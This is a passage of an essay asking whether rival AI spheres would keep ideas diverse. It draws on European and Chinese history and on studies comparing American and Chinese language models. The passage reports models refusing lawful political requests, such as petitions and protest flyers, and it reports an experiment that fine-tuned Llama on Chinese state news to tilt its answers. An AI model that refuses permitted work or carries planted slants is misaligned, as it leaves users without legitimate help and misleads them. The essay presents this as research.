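David Hume gave an early version of the argument in his 1742 essay on the arts and sciences. He wrote that small states help learning by "stopping the progress of authority as well as that of power" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Hume on the Rise And Progress of the Arts And Sciences*, 2022). He thought a great reputation could silence criticism as effectively as a king could, but that neighbouring states that trade and exchange ideas are too jealous of each other to accept one another's opinions easily. His examples included Descartes's philosophy, which the French admired until foreigners exposed its weaknesses, and Newton's theory, which got its severest scrutiny from abroad. Like Mill after him, he contrasted this with China, where he believed nobody dared to challenge Confucius.

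The economic historian Joel Mokyr explained the mechanism in more detail in *A Culture of Growth* (2016). Between about 1500 and 1700, European rulers and churches tried to suppress many new ideas, but they were rivals and rarely managed to act together. A thinker in trouble could move, or send his manuscript to a printer elsewhere. Hobbes wrote *Leviathan* in Paris, and Locke wrote his *Letter Concerning Toleration* while hiding in Amsterdam. Scholars also belonged to what they called the Republic of Letters, a network that circulated books, letters and criticism across the continent. Mokyr thinks Europe needed both the division and the network. Without the network, each author would have had only the readers in his own small country.

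Galileo's case shows how division into rival states could keep a writer's ideas in circulation without protecting the writer. In 1633 the Church banned his *Dialogue* on the motion of the Earth and confined him to his house. A Latin translation appeared in Strasbourg two years later, and in 1638 a printer in Leiden published his next major work. The debate continued, and humanity learned from it, but Galileo remained under house arrest until he died.

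In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel makes the bolder claim that the modern world benefited most from Rome by its falling and never returning. He argues that a restored empire could have blocked changes that rival states had to allow. But those states were far from uniform spheres because, as Scheidel also emphasises, power was divided inside them. A medieval king had to bargain with nobles, bishops, self-governing towns and assemblies that could refuse him taxes.

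There were also many more European states. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) counts 37 in the year 600 and 114 in 1300. If each state independently has an even chance of banning a book, the chance that every state bans it is one in eight with three states and about one in a million with twenty.

### What happened where the ban applied

If a ban in one place doesn't end a debate, scholarship should decline where the censors are strong and continue elsewhere. For *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, Blasutto and de la Croix (2023) listed members of universities and academies and counted each person's publications in modern library catalogues, including later editions. The Church issued its first Roman list of forbidden books in 1559, between the two periods in the table.

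| | Published scholars, 1470–1539 | Published scholars, 1680–1749 | Median publications each, 1470–1539 | Median publications each, 1680–1749 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 401 | 782 | 93 | 27 |
| Spain and Portugal | 99 | 201 | 47 | 6 |
| Germany and Austria | 489 | 2,069 | 47 | 97 |
| Great Britain and Ireland | 57 | 958 | 77 | 137 |
| All Europe | 1,320 | 5,602 | 53 | 51 |

Italy's scholars had been among the most productive in Europe, but by the second period they were well below average. Europe as a whole had four times as many published scholars as before, and the typical scholar published about as much as before. Hume's argument predicts this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that censorship caused Italy's decline, because Italy also suffered plagues, wars and a loss of trade.

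To separate these causes, Blasutto and de la Croix built a model in which each generation of authors draws on the books the last one left behind. They estimate that without censorship the average logarithm of publications per scholar in Italy would have been 43 per cent higher. If Italian incomes had not fallen, it would have been only 12 per cent higher. These figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions. In the model, the Church suppresses only 18 per cent of non-conformist books, yet the share of authors who are non-conformist falls from 52 to 29 per cent. About half of the damage comes from talented people choosing safer subjects. A sphere's rulers might likewise be able to stop most people from asking certain questions by punishing very few.

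Italy also shows why counting borders can mislead. It contained many independent states, including Venice, Florence and the Papal States, but one Church issued the list of forbidden books for all of them. Enforcement varied, and Blasutto and de la Croix allow for this in one version of their model, but competition between the states didn't prevent the decline. The border that protected the debate separated places where different authorities decided what people could print. Two AI spheres with separate governments but the same underlying models might be more like Florence and Rome than like Rome and Leiden.

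### Scholars who moved

Scholars, as well as books, crossed borders. To study how professors chose where to work, de la Croix, Docquier and colleagues identified 47,897 scholars who worked at 198 European universities and similar institutions between 1000 and 1800 (*The Academic Market and the Rise of Universities*). They measured a scholar's ability by his presence in today's library catalogues and on Wikipedia, and a university's quality by its best recent scholars. Professors preferred good universities and ones near their birthplace. Abler professors cared more about quality and less about distance, so they travelled further and gathered at the best universities.

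To estimate how much this mattered, de la Croix and colleagues assumed that good scholars make each other more productive. In their main version, the output of a group is the square of the sum of the square roots of its members' abilities. Two scholars of ability 9 would produce 9 each if they worked apart, or 18 together with no interaction, but at the same university they would produce

(√9 + √9)² = 36.

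Under this assumption, the attraction of good universities raised Europe's academic output by about 54 per cent before the Black Death, by 33 per cent before the invention of the printing press, and by 30 per cent at the start of the Scientific Revolution. After 1650 the gain was only 10 to 15 per cent, partly because there were so many universities by then.

The size of these gains depends largely on how much the formula assumes scholars helped each other. If they didn't help each other at all, the gain would be zero, and if they helped each other more than the main version assumes, it could reach 90 per cent. The simulation compares scholars who sought out good universities with scholars who didn't. It doesn't model closed borders, so it can't show how much Europe would have lost if each ruler had kept his professors at home.

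Shared institutions made it possible for scholars to move between rival states. Professors everywhere taught in Latin and followed similar curricula, and from the end of the thirteenth century the Church granted universities a licence that let their doctors teach anywhere in Europe. The Church, which later banned Galileo's book, had therefore helped to create the market in which scholars could move. Rival AI spheres would need some equivalent, such as qualifications that both recognised, and their rulers might have little reason to agree on one.

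Even in this open market, only about a tenth of scholars taught at more than one university. Lodovico Settala, a physician in Milan who taught at nearby Pavia, turned down offers from the King of Spain, the Duke of Bavaria, the Duke of Tuscany, Bologna and Venice because he preferred to stay with his fourteen children. If a scholar with five offers from abroad stayed, competing states were not much of a remedy for peasants, who received no such offers.

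### Free cities

The economists Michel Serafinelli and Guido Tabellini asked why some cities produced so many more creative people than others. They matched 21,906 famous artists, writers, scientists and business people, born in Europe between the eleventh and nineteenth centuries, with data on the cities where they were born and died. They were especially interested in communes, cities that governed themselves and protected trade, movement and some freedom from censorship.

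In the century when a city became a commune, births of famous creative people per resident rose by about a quarter of the average rate. They rose further in the next century, and the city also attracted nearly twice as many famous people from elsewhere. Births had not been rising before the city became a commune. Neither a city's population nor its wages predicted creativity, which is surprising if art and science depend mostly on wealth.

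A rising merchant class could have both demanded self-government and paid for paintings, in which case the commune itself might not have mattered. To deal with this, Serafinelli and Tabellini looked at cities that became communes when others in their region did, for example because a local lord had died or a dispute between pope and emperor had weakened both. This raised the estimated effect to nearly half the average birth rate. The method fails if the same regional events encouraged creativity in some other way, though Serafinelli and Tabellini controlled for the creativity of neighbouring cities. Their measure of fame comes from a database that volunteers helped to compile, which is probably biased towards men and the English-speaking world.

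This evidence is about freedom inside cities, not the number of states. Many cities that gained from becoming communes had neighbours that were under the same distant ruler but gained nothing because they lacked that freedom. The case for several powers still has some support, because communes often arose where no lord was strong enough to stop them, and many lost their autonomy when large states consolidated. Division between rulers probably helped create freedom under them, but it did so by leaving the rulers weak at home, whereas a power with AGI could be strong at home however many rivals it had abroad.

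### What division cost

Europe's rival states fought constantly, and their subjects paid for the wars through taxes. Ko and colleagues report that taxes per head, measured in silver, were roughly four times as high in Europe as in China. They argue that Chinese unity was a response to geography. Nomads from the northern steppe were too dangerous for a small state to resist, whereas Europe faced weaker threats from several directions, which separate states could defend against better than a single empire. In their data, each extra nomadic attack per decade is associated with a rise of 6 to 8 percentage points in the long-run probability that China was united.

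Unity spared China the cost of competing armies, and its population grew faster in peacetime. But when the empire failed, the whole country suffered. Ko and colleagues count five wars in China before 1750 that killed more than five million people, compared with two in Europe. During the Mongol conquest, China's population fell by roughly 30 million, to 75 million. After the fall of Rome, the Black Death was the only population collapse that struck all of Europe. Ko and colleagues say that figures for medieval deaths are very rough, but they suggest that division helped protect Europe from widespread collapse, even though it made war more common.

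They conjecture that China also lost its technological lead because of these collapses. When craftsmen and scholars carried most knowledge in their heads, a society that lost a third of its people lost much of what they knew. A sphere that kept its knowledge in computers would lose less. The insurance also protected Europe mainly against outsiders, who rarely threatened the whole continent at once. Three AI spheres that covered the world would have no outsiders. The worst shock they faced might be a war with each other, which their rivalry makes possible.

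Unified empires could also be inventive. Under the Song dynasty (960–1279), China had movable type, gunpowder weapons, paper money and the magnetic compass, most of them centuries before Europe did. Hume's followers can answer that the Song also faced powerful rivals to the north. But then division should also have helped India, which was divided for most of its history and had no industrial revolution of its own. Europe had been divided for more than a thousand years before it pulled ahead. Kenneth Pomeranz argued in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that the richest parts of China were about as prosperous as England until well into the eighteenth century, and that England then pulled ahead because of coal and American land.

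We have essentially one Europe and one China to compare, so nobody can settle the question statistically. I think rival states probably made new ideas harder to suppress, because we can follow particular books and authors across borders. I am much less certain that this explains why Europe became rich.

### How Britain came to abolish slavery

Rulers have a practical incentive to adopt scientific ideas that they lack with moral ideas, because a better cannon wins battles while freeing slaves may simply make them poorer. The states that sheltered each other's heretics also ran the Atlantic slave trade, and their rivalry helped keep it going. For decades, British defenders of the trade argued that if Britain gave it up, France would take it over and Africans would be no better off.

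The British campaign against the slave trade began among religious dissenters. England imprisoned thousands of Quakers in the seventeenth century but let them worship from 1689. In 1688, four men in Germantown, Pennsylvania, sent their fellow Quakers a protest against slavery. The Quakers of Philadelphia argued about it, on and off, for almost ninety years before they forbade members to own slaves in 1776. The schoolteacher Anthony Benezet, one of the Philadelphia Quakers, wrote pamphlets that reached John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, and Thomas Clarkson, who became the campaign's chief investigator. When twelve men founded the campaign's London committee in 1787, nine were Quakers.

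The committee depended on freedoms that a uniform sphere wouldn't allow. Clarkson interviewed sailors in Bristol and Liverpool about conditions on the ships. Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano, who had both been slaves, published books in London. Hundreds of thousands of people stopped buying West Indian sugar. In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, mostly from people who couldn't vote.

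Influence from outside Britain mattered too, sometimes helping abolition and sometimes hindering it. The American Revolution helped. Christopher Brown argues in *Moral Capital* (2006) that slavery became a test of national virtue when colonists and their British critics accused each other of hypocrisy about liberty. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, after a huge slave revolt in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, but the French Revolution mostly set the British campaign back. Many British politicians came to associate abolition with revolution and massacre instead of following France's example, and the campaign nearly stopped for a decade. It recovered after Napoleon restored slavery in 1802, because opposing the slave trade was then a way of opposing France. In 1806 abolitionists persuaded Parliament to ban the supply of slaves to foreign colonies, partly as a war measure, and a general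 ban on the trade followed in 1807.

Denmark announced in 1792 that it would end its slave trade, before the British government had acted. The Danish government did so partly because the strength of British dissent led it to expect that Britain would soon abolish the trade.

Slavery itself lasted in most of the British Empire until the 1830s. Enslaved people in the Caribbean had the most reason to object, but they could neither leave nor petition. Tens of thousands of them rebelled in Jamaica at the end of 1831. The rebellion and the planters' brutal suppression of it strengthened the case for the Slavery Abolition Act of 1833. The Act paid slave owners £20 million but did not compensate the people they had enslaved.

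We can't measure exactly how much abolition owed to dissent at home and how much to foreign example, but dissent seems to have mattered more. Abolition might have come a decade or two earlier or later without the American quarrel or the war with Napoleon, but it is hard to see who would have raised the question at all without Quakers, petitions and a fairly free press. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape reached a similar conclusion in a 1999 paper on why Britain then spent so much on suppressing other countries' slave trades. They estimated the cost at nearly 2 per cent of national income a year for sixty years, and traced the effort mainly to religious dissenters who wanted to reform their own society and held the balance of power in Parliament.

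Other countries turned against the slave trade partly because Britain pressured them. Britain paid Spain and Portugal to sign treaties against the trade, and its navy searched their ships. Brazil began to enforce a ban in 1850, after British warships had entered its harbours to seize slave ships. Under defence dominance, a sphere that kept slaves would be safe from this kind of military pressure, and its rivals would have to rely on persuasion.

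Foreign example seems to have done more for women's suffrage, at least once some countries had adopted it. Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan (1997) studied when 133 countries gave women the vote between 1890 and 1990. As the century went on, national politics and organisations mattered less and international influences mattered more. By the end, new states usually included women as a matter of course. But New Zealand went first, in 1893, after women there had collected nearly 32,000 signatures for the vote that year. Their campaign had grown out of a temperance movement that started in the United States, where most women still couldn't vote. American women had developed arguments that their own government rejected, and a foreign government acted on them. The second society helped a great deal, but only because women in the first had been free to organise.

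### Germany after forty years apart

The division of Germany comes closer than any other case to an experiment with two spheres. From 1949 to 1990, two governments ruled people who had shared a language, schools and laws. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln, in *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007), used surveys from 1997 and 2002 to study how the division had affected people's preferences. The surveys asked whether the state or private forces should be responsible for the financial security of the unemployed, the sick, the old and others in need.

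East Germans were much more likely than West Germans to say the state should be responsible for people's financial security, even when Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln compared people with similar incomes. The gap was shrinking, and they estimated that it would close in one to two generations (about twenty to forty years). They calculated that about a third of the convergence came from old people dying and young people growing up, and the rest from people changing their minds.

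Communism probably explains only part of the gap. Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann (2020) showed that the two regions had differed before the division. The future East already had a larger working class, lower church attendance and more women in work. The millions who emigrated before the Berlin Wall was built may also have left behind a population more sympathetic to the regime. The gap has closed slowly. Mariia Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln (2023) found that East Germans still wanted more from the state nearly three decades after reunification.

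Separate regimes can apparently make similar populations differ within a lifetime, which is encouraging for a defender of spheres, because diversity between spheres might grow back even if they started out alike. The change was also partly reversible. But it began to reverse because one of the two regimes had collapsed, and an East German who was forty in 1990 would have been between sixty and eighty by the time the gap was due to close. East Germany also had to rely on teachers and newspapers to shape opinion, while most of its population could watch West German television, so AI tutors could probably change people's opinions more than it did.

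The freer society sometimes learned from the less free one. East Germany had expected mothers to work and provided nurseries, while West Germany had favoured a male breadwinner. Barbara Boelmann, Anna Raute and Uta Schönberg (2021) found that West German mothers who moved east soon began returning to work after childbirth about as quickly as their new colleagues, while East German mothers who moved west mostly kept their own habits. Local mothers also began returning to work sooner in West German firms that hired more East Germans after reunification.

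I think this is the best historical example of what a second sphere could offer. For forty years, West Germans had been free to discuss working mothers and read about East German nurseries, but some changed how they lived only after working beside women who combined work and motherhood differently. This required an open border and a society in which a woman could adopt a foreign custom without asking permission.

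### Trials inside one state

China's central government often runs local trials of the kind that Cai and Treisman described, testing a policy in a few places before deciding whether to extend it to the whole country. In *Policy Experimentation in China* (2021), Shaoda Wang and David Yang collected data on 633 such experiments since 1980, in areas from taxation to health insurance.

Wang and Yang found that the trials were often misleading. In more than 80 per cent of them, the places chosen were richer than average. Local officials also put extra money and effort into making the trials succeed, since success could help their careers. Suppose a policy would raise incomes by 2 per cent in a typical county and by 4 per cent in a rich one, and extra spending during the trial adds another 3 percentage points. A trial in the rich county will show a gain of 7 per cent, but a typical county will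 gain only 2 per cent when the government extends the policy to everyone. They conclude that the central government didn't fully correct for either problem.

Better statistics could fix much of this, and a government with AGI would have them. It could choose counties at random and notice the extra spending. The choice of what to try would be harder to fix. One of China's most important reforms began illegally in 1978, when farmers in the village of Xiaogang secretly divided their collective's land among their households. Their harvest improved, provincial officials protected them, and within about five years most of rural China farmed this way. If an AI system had watched every field and reported every breach of the rules, the authorities might have stopped the farmers before the harvest.

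Rulers can also ignore a successful trial. In 1985 the Chinese government let couples in Yicheng, a county in Shanxi province, have two children if they married late and waited between births, while limiting most urban couples elsewhere to one. By the 2000 census, Yicheng's population had grown more slowly than China's as a whole, which suggested the stricter rule was unnecessary. The government kept the one-child policy until the end of 2015.

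## Observation of AI models: how far systems from different powers differ

The societies in these historical cases got their ideas from many people, whereas residents of an AI sphere would get much of their advice, teaching and news from a few models. Whether two spheres could serve as separate experiments therefore depends partly on how much their models differ. Researchers who compare American and Chinese models have found large differences on a few political subjects and much smaller ones on most others.

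### How models describe political figures

In 2024, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues tested 19 then-current models from eight countries (*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*). Because models tend to answer direct questions about their opinions inconsistently, the researchers instead asked each one to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, in up to six languages. In a new conversation, they showed the model each description it had written and asked what the writer probably thought of the person.

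Buyl and colleagues found that American models prompted in English wrote more favourably about Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models prompted in Chinese wrote more favourably about Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. But the largest regional difference they found was between models from Arab countries and the rest. The world would lose that difference if it divided into an American and a Chinese sphere, each using only its own models.

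Models from the same country also differed in 2024. In the United States, Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok towards people associated with equality and the environment, while Grok was more favourable towards defenders of national sovereignty. In China, Alibaba's model leaned further towards the United States and Europe than Baidu's did. A resident who could choose between companies therefore had a choice of outlooks.

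Some of the differences may come from how the models judge tone, because each model graded its own descriptions. The list of people also contains too many Westerners, especially Americans. Language mattered about as much as origin, which suggests that a bilingual user could see part of another bloc's outlook by asking an American model the same question in Chinese.

### What Chinese models refuse to discuss

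Censorship is easier to measure than ideology. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time. DeepSeek and GPT-4o were 2025 models, and the other seven were from 2023.

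Some answers were worse than refusals. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

Pan and Xu suspect that regulation explains much of the gap between Chinese and American models. The gap narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions, so it probably didn't come from general caution or weaker technology. ChatGLM, which refused least of the four Chinese models, was the only one released before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. Pan and Xu acknowledge that they haven't shown causation. If they are right, competition between Chinese companies can't supply much variety on sensitive subjects, because every company has to follow the same rules. By November 2025, 611 services had completed the registration that China requires before a public launch, according to the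 think tank CEIAS.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked newer models for help with lawful, peaceful political activities, such as organising a petition, and changed only the place names and the word for the government between requests. The table gives the share of English-language requests that the models refused. The American models were GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the Chinese ones were Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6.

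| | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi drew up a plan for organising the petition when it was in a Canadian city, but directed the user to official channels when it was in a Chinese city.

The Chinese models refused 24 per cent of requests to express support for a government and 54 per cent of requests to organise people in support of one. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors were more concerned about collective action than about criticism. But the models also refused 42 per cent of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. Liu and colleagues point out that governments can learn from complaints, and that these models block some that might be useful.

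The gap in refusal rates between requests set in China and those set abroad was 62 percentage points in English and about 20 in Chinese. The models deflected, for example by giving heavily qualified help, in 23 per cent of their political answers in Chinese and 2 per cent in English. Counting these answers as refusals widens the gap in Chinese, but it stays smaller than in English.

Chinese models are not generally more reluctant to answer than American ones. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked refusals on a wide range of social issues from July to September 2025. DeepSeek's overall refusal rate was 2.5 per cent in English and 2.7 per cent in Chinese, between GPT-5's 1.2 per cent and GPT-4.1's 3.9 per cent. The models differed more in which subjects they avoided.

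### When restrictions cross the border

The American models in the table refused almost a quarter of the requests about China and practically none of the others. The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, found a similar pattern. Its researchers, working from Australia, asked ten commercial models for material criticising various governments. *An Export We Don't Want* reports that the models refused 34 per cent of requests about five countries that punish such criticism and 14 per cent of requests about five that don't.

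Models differ widely, which the averages don't show. In *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but produced all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no political requests, so a developer can evidently avoid the problem. The Board couldn't determine what caused the refusals, according to Fortune (2026).

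Training data can carry one government's influence into another country's models. Osmonbekov describes a study in *Nature* that found Chinese state-controlled media in a public dataset that developers use for training. The researchers then trained Meta's Llama 2 13B further on 6,400 examples of news scripted by the Chinese state. The retrained model's answers were more favourable to Beijing than the original model's nearly 80 per cent of the time.

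The researchers couldn't repeat this experiment on commercial models, so they asked those models the same questions in two languages. The answer in Chinese was more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions than the answer in English 69 per cent of the time for Claude Sonnet and 88 per cent for Claude Opus. A Chinese dissident in America who asks an American model about the Chinese government in Chinese may therefore get an answer that government helped to shape.

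The border between spheres may not keep their errors separate. Beijing can affect an American company's models without access to the company, because the company collects Chinese text itself. This doesn't show that Beijing deliberately manipulated the companies.

### Values outside politics

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined whether Chinese models share Chinese values on matters such as family, loyalty and divorce. They tested ten Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, and ten American models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. The models answered a 36-item questionnaire about moral foundations such as care, loyalty and purity, and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether actions such as divorce and euthanasia are justifiable. The researchers compared the results with answers from thousands of Chinese and American people.

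Chinese and American models both answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Haslett and colleagues measured how closely each model's pattern of answers matched each person's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. On the World Values Survey questions, the match with Chinese people was on average 0.30 lower than the match with Americans. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. On the moral foundations questionnaire, a model's country of origin made no detectable difference to the gap.

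The questionnaire may partly explain the second result. The average Chinese person's answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of other Chinese individuals, so the questionnaire doesn't distinguish the two populations well. The World Values Survey questions don't have this problem, but Haslett and colleagues had to leave out several models that refused to answer some of them.

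Other tests of DeepSeek mostly gave similar results. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5 all closely matched American survey answers when prompted in English. Only GPT-4.1, an American model, came close to Chinese answers, and it did so when prompted in Chinese. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025) found no significant difference between DeepSeek and other models in how they simulated public opinion in the United States and China.

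*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) scored models on Hofstede's cultural dimensions after prompting each in its own country's language. Taken together, Qwen and DeepSeek reflected Chinese values fairly closely, but on some dimensions, including acceptance of unequal power, DeepSeek was closer to the American models than to Chinese culture.

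Haslett and Buyl disagree partly about method. Haslett and colleagues required a single number in reply to each question, a kind of test Buyl and colleagues distrust. But the two studies also covered different subjects, so both could be right. A developer that must satisfy Chinese censors has a strong reason to change what its model writes about Hong Kong but little reason to change what it writes about divorce.

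### Similar answers to open questions

The similarity extends to tasks with no correct answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, took 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as for slogans, stories and ideas, and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the answers were. The average similarity between two models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

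China's DeepSeek-V3 had a similarity score of 0.82 with Alibaba's Qwen-max and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, so it was almost as similar to the American model as to the other Chinese one. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues don't know why models from different countries converge. Developers may use the same data, or one model's output may end up in another's training set.

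Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that the similarity scores make models look more alike than they are. Jiang and colleagues compared the scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which average only about 0.11. But an answer comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief will score about 0.7 because both are short metaphors about time. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs expressing different ideas scored above 0.8, depending on how they identified different ideas. Pairs in the original study passed that mark two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

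They also object that nobody measured how repetitive people are. Of the metaphors they examined from the original study, 90 per cent compared time to a river, but people have made that comparison since ancient Greece.

For spheres, it is more useful to compare pairs of models from the same country with pairs from different countries. The objection about unrelated requests matters less here, because both of DeepSeek's scores are based on the same requests. The evidence is still thin, since Jiang and colleagues chose these pairs as examples of especially high similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues generated new answers with 15 newer models, but all of them were American, so those answers can't show whether the similarity between models from different countries has lasted.

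### What the similarity does to the experiments

In the formal models, extra attempts help much less when they share a common cause. If parents in both spheres ask their models how to raise a shy child and get the same bad advice, parents in neither sphere can see a better result in the other. Nobody has measured whether this happens, because the tests covered survey questions and creative writing more than practical advice. But the results give little reason to expect Chinese and American models to advise parents very differently.

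The models differ on whether workers may organise, but much of that difference is one side's refusal to help. A refusal gives the other sphere no new idea to examine. It also makes it harder for people to contest practices that harm them, and Anderson and Kitcher consider such contestation essential for noticing moral mistakes. The political difference between the two groups of models therefore contributes less to moral learning than its size suggests, although their contrasting descriptions of political figures give readers something to compare.

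A defender of spheres can reply that similar models don't make similar societies. Two governments could take the same advice about criminal justice and still pass opposite laws, and their courts, schools and families would differ anyway. This reply is strong today, when people make most of these decisions, but it would be weaker in a sphere where models helped draft court rulings and plan lessons.

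The models could also become less alike. The *Nature* experiment changed Llama's answers about China with only 6,400 examples, so a power that wanted its models to give distinctive answers about marriage or religion could probably train them to. The models may be similar now only because no power has tried very hard to make them differ. But the new answers would reflect the rulers' values, which residents might not share.

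### Whether models make their users alike

If people come to think like the AI model they use, a sphere with one dominant model would become more uniform even if its rulers never asked for that.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes how this might happen. An AI system learns what people believe, and people treat its answers as new evidence. They become more confident, and the system then learns from their stronger beliefs. The same evidence counts again each time round. If N is the number of agents, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the degrees of trust that people and the AI place in each other, the critical point is

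(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1.

The group's beliefs converged on the truth when the left side was 0.9, but they converged on a false value in all 15 simulations when it was 1.1.

For a group of 101 agents, the critical point comes when both degrees of trust are 0.1. For about a million agents, it comes when both are 0.001, which makes a large sphere with one AI system look very dangerous. However, this assumes that the AI's trust in each person stays the same as the population grows. If the AI divides a fixed amount of trust among all its users, λ₂ falls as N grows, and population size stops mattering. The model also assumes that the belief has a true value, so it fits estimates of the crime rate better than views on divorce.

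The same paper found sudden, lasting drops in diversity in records of real conversations after OpenAI released new versions of GPT. The drops are consistent with the loop, but a new version can also attract different users or lead existing users to use it for different tasks. Either could reduce the variety of conversations without changing anyone's beliefs.

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment in which 118 people from India and the United States completed writing tasks that drew on their own cultures, with and without suggestions from a Western-centred model. With suggestions, the Indian participants wrote in a more Western style, and what they wrote about changed too. The suggestions saved the Americans more effort than the Indians.

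The experiment is better evidence that AI suggestions change writing than that they change values. A woman who accepts a suggested sentence about a festival may still celebrate it as before. The experiment also doesn't show whether she would keep the new style once the suggestions stopped. It had 118 participants and one kind of task, so we can't use it to estimate how large the effect would be over years of use.

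If the effect lasts, its consequences depend on whose model people use. Indians who use an American model would become more like Americans, which would reduce the difference between the countries. If India used a model built around one Indian tradition, the country might stay distinct from America while its own minorities drifted towards that tradition. A national model could therefore protect diversity between spheres while reducing diversity within them, especially if the government allowed no other model.

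### Steering, retraining and open models

Users can try to change a model's defaults by telling it what they want. In the tests by Schaeffer and colleagues, asking a model to write a metaphor as a poet known for startling imagery made the wording much more varied. The most common idea's share of classifiable answers also fell, from 48 to about 34 per cent. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. Values seem harder to shift. In the survey tests by Haslett and colleagues, telling a model that it was Chinese or American raised its match with people from that country by about 0.04 on the World Values Survey questions, and so did prompting it in that country's language. Both effects are small compared with the overall gap of 0.30.

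Developers could do more than users can. Researchers working on pluralistic alignment aim to build models that serve people with different values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three ways a model might do this. It could present the whole range of reasonable answers, adopt whichever perspective a user asks for, or give different answers in the same proportions as a chosen population.

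Current training methods may work against all three. Developers often train models with reward models, programs that score answers in place of a human judge. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of many answers and found that these scores matched people's ratings less well when people disagreed or when several answers were about equally good. If a reward model prefers one of several equally good answers, training can teach the model to give that one and neglect the others.

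Even a model that could adopt any perspective would not guarantee diversity within a sphere, because the office that writes the sphere's rules could still choose one perspective for everyone.

Smaller countries and groups can also build their own models. Teuken, a small model, was one of the clearest outliers in the tests by Buyl and colleagues. Its German developers designed it to reflect European values better than English-centred models do. Its size may account for some of its unusual answers, but a group evidently doesn't need a superpower's resources to make a model that answers differently from the others.

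Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make it harder to seal off a sphere, but they can carry restrictions across borders as well as ideas. Liu and colleagues explain that a developer can put a restriction either in the software around a model, where it affects only that company's service, or in the weights, the numbers that training produces, where it stays with every copy of the model. They couldn't tell from their tests which kind they were seeing. But two small open-weight models, one American and one Chinese, together refused 37 per cent of requests set in China and 22 per cent of those set in a foreign democracy, so some of the political restriction may be in the weights.

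Retraining can undo some of these restrictions. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided.

An open model matters most to someone whose own sphere offers her only one view. If she can run a foreign model on a laptop, she can learn about places that the official model leaves out, under rules her government didn't write. But her government could ban the download, search her computer or require every device to run only approved models. The laptop model would probably also be weaker than the official one, so she might have to give up better medical or legal advice or keep using the official model for it. Knowing about another society is also only one of the conditions for leaving her own sphere.

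## Analyses of lock-in after AGI: whether several spheres would stay open, freeze or merge

A government that bans foreign models this year may fall within a decade, and its successor may lift the ban. AGI could make such changes much rarer. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that people with AGI could build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years. If they are right, AI spheres might stay open to change, they might freeze, or one of them might absorb or dwarf the rest.

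### How values could outlast their authors

Past rulers could leave written instructions, but other people had to interpret them. The Bible, for example, records too little of its writers' thinking for anyone to know what they would have said about embryo research. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that values could instead be stored in a mind. A ruler could spend years teaching an AI system how to apply his doctrine to hard cases, or perhaps have his own brain copied into a computer. Centuries later, officials with a new problem could start up the stored mind and ask it.

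A stored mind is a very long string of digits, and hardware occasionally corrupts one. Engineers can correct these errors by keeping several copies and resetting each digit to the value most copies show. If each copy of a digit has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong by the next check, the chance that most copies are wrong is about 0.03 per cent with three copies and about 0.001 per cent with five. The method works only if the errors are independent. A fire would destroy every copy in a building, so a careful ruler would keep copies in distant places.

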